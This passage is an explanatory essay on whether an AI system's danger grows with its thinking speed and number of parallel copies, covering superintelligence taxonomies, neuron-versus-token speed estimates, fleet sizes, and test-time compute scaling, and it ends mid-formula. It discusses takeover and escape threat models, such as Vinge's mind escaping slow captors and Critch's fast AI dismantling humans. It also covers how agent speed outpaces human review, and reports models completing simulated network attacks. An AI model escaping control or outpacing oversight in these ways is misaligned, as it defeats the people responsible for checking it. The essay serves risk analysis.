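# Does an AI's danger to humans grow with its speed and the number of things it can do at once?

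## What does it mean to say that a faster AI is a more dangerous one?

Computer chips switch far faster than nerve cells fire, and a company that has trained an AI model can run as many copies of it as its hardware allows. Writers on AI risk have argued for decades that this speed and copying could give an AI system power over people even if it were no smarter than they are, because it could reach the same conclusions sooner or in many places at once. If they are right, the danger can grow as the supply of hardware grows, even without new insight into how intelligence works.

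Andrew Critch, a researcher who has spent more than a decade making the case for AI risk, gives the strongest popular version of the argument that faster AI is more dangerous. He shows people a film slowed so far that the people in it hardly move. Then he asks them to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act ten million times faster than humans, and so get through ten million years of their own time. To such systems, people would be almost as motionless as plants or rocks, and the systems could take them apart for fuel or carbon. He points out that human civilization shows little regard for plants or insects.

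The ten-million figure compares a processor, which ticks about a billion times a second, with a neuron, which fires at most about a hundred times a second. At that ratio, one second for a human would be 116 days for a machine. Working AI systems run nowhere near that fast, since a single step of thought takes a great many ticks. But a system that lost a factor of 100,000 to inefficiency would still think a hundred times faster than a person and fit a century of thought into a year. Critics answer that machinery, chemistry and human replies would still take as long as they do now. Critch himself says that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger, only that it is a big deal in a lot of scenarios. He tried the argument on about thirty people and found that it made them more thoughtful, which is evidence of how persuasive it is but not of how large the danger is.

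The comparison with plants also involves differences other than speed. A tree is slow, but it also makes no plans, has no tools, and stands among people who want timber and farmland. Judging what speed contributes to danger means separating its effects from theirs.

### Speed, copies, experience and quality

The usual distinction between three kinds of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human mind does, only much faster, and a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects working together. *Collective superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry by Leo and Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the whole must vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many general domains. Their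 companion entry, *Quality superintelligence*, defines a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far more intelligent, so that it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The reading guide compares the three kinds to the ways one baker can improve on another, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

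Serial speed is how many steps of thought one system completes in a given time when each step needs the result of the one before. Parallel copies are instances of the same AI model running at the same time. The two are easy to confuse because both produce more thinking per hour, but they help with different jobs. The guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Copies help only when a job can be split into parts, and they spend some of their effort keeping each other informed.

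When a job can be split, copies of an AI can work on many fronts at once, where a front is any target, conversation or line of attack that needs its own attention. A single fast thinker would have to switch between them. A person can give full attention to about one serious conversation at a time, while a model running in a thousand copies could hold a thousand and drop the ones that were going badly.

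Quality of thought is how good a system's conclusions are when it has all the time it needs. Experience is the record of past actions and results from which a system has learned. It is not one of Bostrom's three forms, though the guide lists shared memories among the possible advantages of digital minds. A person lives through each day once, but an AI developer can store records of what a system did and what resulted, then train on them many times, a technique called experience replay.

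For language models, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, these quantities have units. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. It writes them one at a time, each depending on those before it, so tokens per second is a natural measure of its serial speed. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it. The owner of that compute can use it to let one copy think for longer or to run more copies. An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, in pursuit of a task. Its pace depends both on its tokens per second and on how long it waits for code to finish and for recipients to reply.

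Bostrom illustrates great serial speed with a brain emulation, a human brain copied into software. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces his passage, in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. In the same passage, the emulation running at ten thousand times human speed watches a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours, though about an hour and a quarter is more accurate, since a cup takes a little under half a second to fall a metre. Whether it could write the thesis in an afternoon depends on the subject. Four hours at that speed are 40,000 hours of thought, ample for a thesis in philosophy, but a thesis in biology would have to wait for the cells to grow.

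### The fast dog

Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, distinguished thinking faster from thinking better. He asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind sped up enormously, and doubted that even a thousand years of "doggy living" would yield one human insight. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argued that runaway growth in machine intelligence may not be close. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a version of Vinge's dog example among Walsh's arguments. However fast it thinks, a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, so faster computers will not necessarily ever become smarter than people.

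Vinge still thought that speed could be dangerous. In the same passage, he asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He says the prisoner would surely work out an escape within some years of the prisoner's own time. Five such years would take less than three minutes on the masters' clock. Vinge calls a mind that is faster than a human's but no better in quality "weakly superhuman", and keeps "strong superhumanity" for minds of a better kind. His thought experiment assumes, though, that the prisoner can find a way out by thinking. The extra years of thought would help much less if the only way out were through a wall that takes a month to dig through.

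The *AGI Safety Literature Review* gives two replies to Vinge's dog argument. An AI system might have better mental representations than people have, which would give it quality as well as speed. And a brain emulation would start at human level, so speeding it up would not be like speeding up a dog. The second reply partly concedes Vinge's point, because it depends on the emulation already having the quality that the dog lacks, which speed then multiplies. The dog argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that speed would help a system that cannot do a task at all, but it gives little reassurance about a system that already does the task as well as a competent person.

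Greater speed can sometimes produce greater quality. A chess program that examines positions twice as fast can look further ahead in the same three minutes, and its moves improve because searching through more possible moves gives better results. Speeding up the dog would not improve its chess, because it has no such procedure. In the guide's summary, Bostrom also allows that each of his three forms could eventually bring about the other two. A fast mind, for example, might spend centuries of its own subjective time designing a better one. The three forms therefore differ in what they can do directly but have the same indirect reach.

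### Ability, access and aims

The harm an AI system could do to people depends on its abilities, its access to the world, and the aims that it or its user pursues. In the same way, a gardener and a logger are equally fast compared with a tree, but only the logger aims to cut it down, and can't do so without a saw and a road into the forest.

Researchers on AI risk make much the same division. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate a system's intrinsic capabilities and propensities (its tendencies to behave in one way or another) from its surroundings, which include the setting where people deploy it, the means it has of affecting the world, and the permissions people give it to use those means. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also treats capability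 and propensity as separate things to assess, and warns that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives a model the ability to do dangerous work, through simulated tools, so that it can measure the model's inclination separately. The tools cover four areas (cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons and the system's own proliferation), and the experiment measures how often the model chooses to use them under pressure.

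*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) concludes that capabilities are "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Nobody has a formula for combining these sources of risk into a single number. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats capability, autonomy, external access, persistence and strategic competence as five separate variables, and cautions that scoring each from 0 to 1 would not make them interchangeable or show how much weight each deserves. The paper also defines a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), between what AI systems can do at time t and what those controlling them can do. Speed plausibly affects both terms, because controlling a system depends partly on being able to react before it has finished acting.

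Speed affects ability more directly than any other part of a threat, but it adds to ability only when time is short. A code-breaker who needs a year to read a message that is useful for only a week is effectively unable to read it. Working a hundred times faster, the code-breaker could read it in under four days. When there is plenty of time, the same speed-up does little more than shorten the wait.

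People grant most of the access an AI system has. A fast system without a network connection is as disconnected as a slow one, unless it persuades someone to connect it, a possibility that Stix and colleagues take seriously for future systems. But speed changes how much a system can do with a given permission. Suppose an office lets an agent send emails without approval and plans to read through them every evening. That check is reasonable if the agent sends twenty emails a day, but poor if it sends twenty thousand.

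Speed does not change an AI's aims. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system's capability does not determine its final goals, and on that view a harmless aim pursued a thousand times faster is still harmless. However, Bostrom also argues that very capable systems with quite different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, above all getting resources, so more ability might make a seemingly harmless aim more harmful. Harm can also occur without a bad aim. Stix and colleagues count "pure malfunctions" among the possible triggers of a loss of control, and a fast system can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices it.

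A faster AI need not be a more dangerous one, as a limiting case from Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) illustrates. Hutter imagines a society of software minds that makes its computers ever more efficient while using a fixed amount of matter. The society becomes extremely fast without harming the people outside it. They soon lose the ability to follow what is going on, and the society comes to resemble a black hole watched from a safe distance. Hutter contrasts this with a society that expands outwards, turning more and more matter into computers of ordinary efficiency. He calls this expansion a threat because it puts people in competition for resources with minds that outclass them.

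### Four shapes of "scales with"

Someone who says that danger grows with speed hasn't yet said how it grows. Let x be the AI's advantage (speed, copies or experience) and y what the AI achieves with it.

The simplest relation between speed and danger is proportional, y = kx, where x is speed, y is danger and k is a constant. A printer that runs twice as fast prints twice as many pages in an hour. People who talk loosely about fast AI often assume that, in the same way, a system a million times faster could do a million times the damage.

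In a logarithmic relation, y = a + b log x, each doubling of x adds the same amount to y. For example, going from one singer to two raises the sound level by about 3 decibels, and so does going from fifty to a hundred. The level keeps rising as more singers join, but each further 3 decibels takes twice as many additional singers as the last.

Other returns have a limit. Suppose a journey takes an hour by car and an hour by ferry. A car ten times as fast cuts the total from two hours to one hour and six minutes, but no car can get it below an hour. The ferry is the bottleneck, the part of a task that can't be sped up and so limits how fast the whole can be done. Hutter considers the possibility that intelligence itself has an upper bound, in which case more computing power would at some point stop producing better thought.

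Finally, the outcome may depend only on rank. If two people run for the last seat on a train, whoever arrives first gets it, and arriving a minute ahead is worth no more than arriving a second ahead. Here y is 1 if x is larger than the rival's and 0 if it is smaller. A slight advantage in speed would be most alarming under this shape, but increasing that advantage enormously would also add the least.

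Real contests mix these shapes, and the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players, shows how. It is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal players expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio of expected points won to points lost by ten. The rating can climb without limit, while the expected score flattens out just below 1.

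A made-up case shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose a program gains 60 rating points each time its speed doubles. A hundredfold speed-up is between six and seven doublings, so it adds about 400 points. If the program began level with its opponent, its expected score rises from 50 to 91 per cent. A second hundredfold speed-up adds the same 400 points but raises the expected score only to 99 per cent, so most of the change in results comes from the first. The formula also assumes that both sides have agreed to play a game with the same pieces and rules. A rating gap therefore measures ability at that game, not what a program has access to or what it aims to do.

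## How fast are today's AI systems, and how many can run at once?

A single copy of a current AI model writes text tens to hundreds of times as fast as a person types. The speed-up in Critch's slowed film is more than ten thousand times as large as that. The largest fleets with published figures run tens of thousands of agents at a time.

### From ticks to tokens

The ten-million figure comes from dividing a one-gigahertz chip's billion cycles a second by the hundred or so times a second that a busy neuron fires. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of how much information people handle, puts the average neuron in the mammalian cortex at only a few spikes a second. At five spikes a second, the ratio becomes 200 million. Because the ratio depends so heavily on which firing rate is chosen, it probably doesn't measure how fast a brain or a computer thinks.

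Neither a tick nor a spike is a thought. A language model consists of layers, each holding a large set of numbers called weights, which transform the output of the layer before. The model makes a full pass through all its layers for every token it writes. At 100 tokens a second, a one-gigahertz chip ticks ten million times per token. A typist at 120 words a minute produces about 2.7 tokens a second, so a neuron firing at 100 times a second fires about 37.5 times per token. The ratio of their speeds is then

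(ticks per second ÷ spikes per second) × (spikes per token ÷ ticks per token) = 10,000,000 × (37.5 ÷ 10,000,000) = 37.5

The chip performs each step ten million times faster but needs hundreds of thousands of times as many steps, so it is about 37 times faster overall.

A brain can do a lot in few steps because billions of neurons work at once. *Artificial Stupidity*, a 2020 paper on the limits of human thinking, cites estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from about 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second. According to the paper, the brain takes up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image, enough time for a neuron firing 100 times a second to fire about ten times. Chips also do many operations per clock tick. The number of operations per second therefore indicates how much total work a brain or chip does, but is a poor guide to how quickly one train of thought moves.

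### How fast people read, speak and type

Zheng and Meister compare human activities in bits per second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an item within a few seconds, and a good guesser can then identify it from about a million possibilities (2^20) by asking 20 questions. Thinking of the item therefore took 20 bits over a few seconds, or at most 10 bits a second.

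Their main example is the typist. At 120 words a minute and five characters a word, an advanced typist makes ten keystrokes a second. Each keystroke selects from dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit on average. That gives

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters. Speech is only a little faster. The recommended pace for narrating a lesson is 160 words a minute, or about 13 bits a second.

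Slow speech and finger movements do not seem to explain why people process information so slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second, while hardly moving. Memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds works out to about 18 bits a second.

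The figure of about 10 bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from 4.9 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Reading is 28 to 45 bits a second, or roughly 340 to 540 words a minute at one bit per character.

The main objection to the estimate is that it leaves out most of what a brain does. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), it counts only distinctions that change the result of the task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates.

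Zheng and Meister answer one version of this objection, that the brain absorbs a great deal from everything it sees without our noticing. In their example, researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, which limited the angles the kittens saw to a 40-degree range out of 180. Even a brain that learned this perfectly would gain only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good reply about what a brain learns from the statistics of a scene, but it doesn't address walking, during which the brain continuously controls dozens of muscles.

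This disagreement barely affects a comparison with language models, because the typist and the model both produce English and the same conversion to bits applies to both. A model writing 100 tokens a second produces about 375 bits a second, which is again about 37 times the typist's 10. Counting bits also ignores the thought behind a choice. A chess player who studies the board for ten minutes and then picks one of thirty legal moves has conveyed about five bits, however much calculation went into the move.

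### Tokens per second, and the trade against copies

In 2025, large models on ordinary graphics processors commonly generated about 50 to 150 tokens a second for each user. Cerebras, which makes specialised chips for running AI models, advertised more than 2,000 tokens a second for some open models. Newer models and chips will have changed both figures, so they are only a rough guide.

A model that produces 100 tokens a second writes 4,500 words a minute, and one that produces 2,000 writes 90,000, about the length of a novel. In the minute a person takes to reply, the slower model can write what would take a typist working at 120 words a minute about 37 minutes, and the faster model can write what would take the typist twelve and a half hours.

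Tokens per second overstate how quickly a model answers, because many models write out long working before they reply. With 5,000 tokens of working and a 100-token answer, a model at 100 tokens a second finishes after 51 seconds. A person who already knew the answer could speak those 75 words in 28. (Whether the extra working makes the answer better is a separate question.)

The speed of each copy also depends on how many copies share the hardware. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and for a large model this takes up much of the time. The fetch takes the same time whether it serves one copy or fifty, so operators use batching, in which a single pass through the layers produces the next token for many copies together. Each additional copy adds a little arithmetic, and it adds some memory traffic because the chip also has to fetch that copy's record of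 its conversation.

Running more copies at once slows each copy but raises the machine's total output. Suppose each pass takes 10 milliseconds to fetch the weights, plus 0.1 milliseconds for each copy in the batch. With n copies, each writes 1000/(10 + 0.1n) tokens a second, and the machine writes n times that in total.

| Copies in the batch | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, whole machine |
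|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 91 | 909 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 900 | 10 | 9,000 |

With 100 copies running, each works at half speed, and the machine produces fifty times as much as it would with one. Going from 100 to 900 copies cuts each copy's speed to a fifth of what it was at 100 and less than doubles the total output, which can never pass 10,000. The machine therefore can't run hundreds of copies as fast as it can run one. Specialised chips such as those from Cerebras reduce this tradeoff by keeping the model's weights in memory on the chip itself, where fetching them takes much less time.

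### Whole tasks on the clock

Writing is only part of an agent's job. It also reads, runs programs, waits for results and redoes what went wrong, so timing a complete task is a better test than measuring writing speed. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such task in unusual detail. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 he used Anthropic's Claude models to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. The job took 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

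The agents worked in loops in which one wrote a piece of code, at least two others checked it for faults, and another made the corrections. At the peak, Sumner ran about 64 agents, which together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that pace, the million or so lines in the final version would have taken 13 hours, but most of the 11 days went on making the code work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and fixing compiler errors, which stop a program from being built, took about 12 hours. In the two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and clearing the rest on Linux alone took another day and a half.

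A year is 33 times as long as 11 days, and it would be easy to conclude that the AI worked 33 times as fast as the engineers. Sumner's figures point to something else. If an engineer works 2,000 hours a year, three of them would have spent 6,000 hours. Sixty-four agents running day and night for 11 days spend 16,896 hours, nearly three times as many. Hour for hour, an agent got through about a third as much of the job as an engineer would have:

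21.3 (agents per engineer) × 4.4 (hours worked per calendar day, relative to an engineer) × 0.355 (progress per hour worked) ≈ 33

So the port finished early because there were many agents and they worked day and night. The one-third figure is a rough estimate. Sumner gives 64 as both the peak number of agents and the number that ran for all 11 days, but his log has many hours with only one or two saved changes, so the average was probably lower. If the average was 32, an agent-hour was worth about 0.7 of an engineer-hour.

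The token counts are consistent with this. The 64 agents wrote 690 million tokens, about 11 a second each, which is a little over four times the typist's rate. They also read 5.9 billion tokens of new text, about 97 a second each, which is roughly eight to thirteen times the human reading rates above. A model reads faster than it writes because it can process the tokens of a given text in parallel but must generate its own one at a time.

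Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and the year of human work is his own estimate, since nobody did the port by hand. The task also suited agents unusually well because it was a close translation of existing code and Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks, which the agents could use to test their work automatically. The port does seem to work in practice. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it), all since fixed, and Willison (2026) found the Rust version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

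The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a smaller comparison, in which nine agents together worked 800 hours and recovered 97 per cent of a gap in performance, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week. If the nine agents ran at the same time without a break, they took under four days. But 800 hours is about ten times what two people work in a week, so here too the agents put in far more working time than the people did.

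The best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes for each model. It is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes people, so it doesn't measure the model's own speed or stamina. METR hired programmers to do the tasks and timed them, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. One task, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, takes people about eight hours. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, managed tasks that take programmers about two seconds, and its successor GPT-5 managed tasks of around three hours. GPT-5's time horizon is about 5,400 times as long, but that doesn't show whether it works faster or slower than GPT-2.

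Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that METR uses the time a task takes people as a stand-in for its difficulty. A model's time horizon would be the same whether it finished a task in forty minutes or three days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is easy to misread on this point because it says METR found that the model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. METR's finding was about tasks that take people that long.

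### Counting a fleet

The number of agents a company has running follows from how much text they produce. If the whole fleet writes T tokens a second and an average agent writes r, then the number of agents is

N = T/r

If a company's agents write 100 billion tokens a day, they write about 1.16 million tokens a second. At the Bun port's rate of roughly 11.3 tokens a second per agent, that would take about 102,000 agents running at once. If each agent wrote 100 tokens a second without pause, it would take only about 11,600. Matching the same output would take about 434,000 people typing without pause. The actual number of agents depends on what they are doing, because an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a test to finish still counts as one agent, although it uses hardly any of the hardware that runs the model.

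In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to a count published by Anthropic and reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If they wrote at the same rate as Sumner's agents, they would produce about 29 billion tokens a day. Sumner's port would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or just under $10 per agent-hour. At that rate, 30,000 agents would cost about $7 million a day. Anthropic pays its own costs rather than list prices, so it presumably spends less, but few organisations could afford to run a fleet of this size.

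On the figures for the port, each agent did the work of about one and a half full-time engineers, because it did a third as much per hour as an engineer but worked more than four times as many hours. The 30,000 agents may not match that, because research is much less tidy than translating code and thousands of agents may not work together as well as 64 did.

Mint also reports that Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent averaged one decision about every 80 seconds. A person could keep up with one agent at that pace, and perhaps several, but the whole fleet made about 370 decisions a second.

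## Does more thinking time produce better decisions?

More thinking time usually produces better decisions, though each doubling tends to help no more than the last. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a rival can answer in a tenth of the time, or take the same time and think ten times as much. How much the extra thinking helps depends on the task.

With extra time, a system can look further ahead, check its work and try a different approach. Checking matters most in long tasks. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. The chance of an error-free plan is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the system has time to check every step and corrects nine errors in ten, the chance rises to 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent, without any new knowledge.

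Researchers study this by keeping a system the same and varying how much computing it may do before it answers. They measure computing by the number of positions a game-playing program examines or the number of tokens a language model uses. A system that runs twice as fast can do twice as much computing before the same deadline, so these experiments also show roughly how much speed helps. They slightly overstate the benefit because a faster model still has to wait for the programs it runs.

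### Search in chess and Hex

If each chess position offers about thirty legal moves, an engine (a program that plays chess) that looks d moves ahead, counting both players' moves, has to examine about

N = 30^d positions, so d = log N / log 30

A computer thirty times as fast can therefore search one move further. Real engines skip most unpromising lines, which reduces the computation needed for each extra move, but the total still multiplies with every move.

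*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes a test of how much this depth improves play. The tester had Stockfish 8, a leading engine released in 2016, play a copy of itself with half the thinking time, then halved the time again, for twelve halvings in all. The table groups his results into three ranges, each covering a sixteenfold increase in search, and uses the Elo formula to convert the average gain from a doubling into an expected score.

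| Positions examined per move | Elo points gained | Average per doubling | Expected score against a copy with half the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,300 | 899 | 225 | 78% |
| 68,300 to 1.1 million | 403 | 101 | 64% |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 97 | 24 | 53% |

Chess programmers often say that doubling the thinking time is worth 70 rating points, which gives an expected score of 60 per cent. That is about right in the middle of the range, but far too low at the bottom and too high at the top. The matches at the top had only about 100 games each, too few to measure such small differences precisely. But *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which drew on more than 110,000 games between later engines, also found that the gains shrink until the curve is almost flat.

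A newer chess engine also gained less from each tenfold increase in search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small neural network in two and a half days by having it play against itself. Without search, it played at about 1,658 Elo. It reached 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000, and 3,251 with 100,000. The step from 100 to 1,000 searches added 469 points, while the step from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137. Even the longest search took an estimated five seconds or less per move.

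*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how the computing power used in training affects skill at Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Andy Jones trained about 200 neural networks and had saved versions of them play some 700 million games against each other. Ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. Doubling it added about 150, which Jones equates to winning roughly two games in three against a network trained with half the compute. The gains were steady until the networks reached perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

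### Why returns are often logarithmic

Jones noticed that a much simpler game gives nearly the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computing power, and the highest number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other draws m, each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). A player with twice as many draws wins two times in three. The odds are n to m, and putting those odds into the Elo formula gives a rating difference of

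D = 400 log10(n/m)

Each doubling of the number of draws then adds 120 points, and each tenfold increase adds 400, however many draws the players already have. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Agents Slow Down* that this holds for any task in which a system makes independent attempts and keeps the best, provided ties are impossible, whether good attempts are common or rare.

The gains slow down because each new best attempt is harder to beat than the last. The hundredth attempt has a one in a hundred chance of being the best so far. Counting the first attempt, the expected number of new bests in n attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 5 after 100 attempts and only about 7.5 after 1,000.

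Tests made up of many tasks can produce the same curve for a different reason. *More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that would take that person an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. If a test has similar numbers of tasks that take people minutes, hours and days, each tenfold increase in the token budget puts about the same number of additional tasks within reach.

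### The same model on a larger budget

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. They let each model submit as many answers as it liked and scored it on its best one. The table shows the average gains. The last column divides each gain by the number of doublings in the token budget, because they increased some budgets much more than others.

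| Test | Budget in tokens | Average gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
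| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues barely raised the budget on TerminalBench, so its scores only appear to stop improving with extra budget, and the gain per doubling is close to the one for FrontierMath. HealthBench scores are flat, and models there had more than 600 times the usual budget but used almost none of it. The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

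The link between thinking time and threat is most direct in hacking. In AISI's test The Last Ones, models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, progress rose linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, and AISI saw no sign of levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no technical skill from the person running the model. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the seven, averaged 9.8 steps on 10 million tokens. In a later comparison with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, AISI put its average at 16 steps.

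An attacker who completes 16 of an attack's 32 steps may still gain nothing, so gradual progress in steps can lead to a sudden increase in harm. AISI found that no model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. According to AISI, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the institute's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have concluded that none of these models could finish the 32-step attack.

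Mathematical research is a harder test, because nobody knows in advance whether a solution is within reach. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI introduced a set of 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. To solve one, a model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, at costs of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

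GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but this disproof does not count towards its score. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that their software had counted the model's usage at about half its true price, so its attempts could cost well over $300. The third disproof actually cost $405. It concerned a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem.

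Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. Spending about eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions, but this is only a loose measure of the returns because some of the money went on solving the same problems again.

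In repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved one problem all six times, for as little as $47, and another all four times. It solved three more in some attempts but not others, at costs from $363 to $1,384. It made 172 attempts at 56 other problems and solved none of them. Thinking faster would have solved the first two problems sooner and might have let it solve the next three before a deadline. For the other 56, the attempts would mostly still have failed, only sooner.

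However, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the running record of results, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. A better model, a larger budget or both may explain the difference.

### Where extra time stops helping

A system that makes a hundred attempts benefits only if it can tell which attempt is best. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by telling models, in half of the runs, whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 points when models got this feedback and 9.3 when they didn't. Many tasks provide such feedback. A programmer can see whether a program crashes, and a hacker can see whether a stolen password opens the account. Someone deciding whether a rival government is bluffing gets no such feedback until it is too late, so a system that spent a subjective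 year on the question might have no better idea which of its theories was correct.

Missing knowledge also limits how much thinking can help. A detective can't work out what is in a victim's bank statements without seeing them, however hard he thinks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares a test of hacking with a test of investigating an attack from a company's records. Success at hacking rose with spending. In the investigation test, the runs that spent more did not necessarily do better, and the best score came from a model that spent less than some of the others. Success depended on whether the agent found the right records and checked its answer against them. If this holds more widely, extra thinking time helps attackers more than it helps the people investigating them. However, this is a single comparison, and the two tests differ in more than which side the agent is on.

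Extra time can also make an answer worse. Each step is another chance to make a mistake, and a system that does not notice the mistake will build on it. In the medical test, models that received no feedback sometimes gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues scored each run by its best answer, so their main results don't show this decline, but in ordinary use people would usually get the last answer.

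A long train of thought can also get stuck. Liu and colleagues gave four commercial agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program, and tracked the best solution so far. Independent attempts would gain 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Several agents gained more than that at first because they learned from their earlier tries, but by the largest budgets all four were gaining less, so fresh starts would have been a better use of the tokens.

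Their suggested explanation is that an agent commits itself early to one approach and then only polishes it. Suppose attempts within an approach have an average score μ and a spread σ. The best of T attempts then scores about

μ + σ√(2 ln T)

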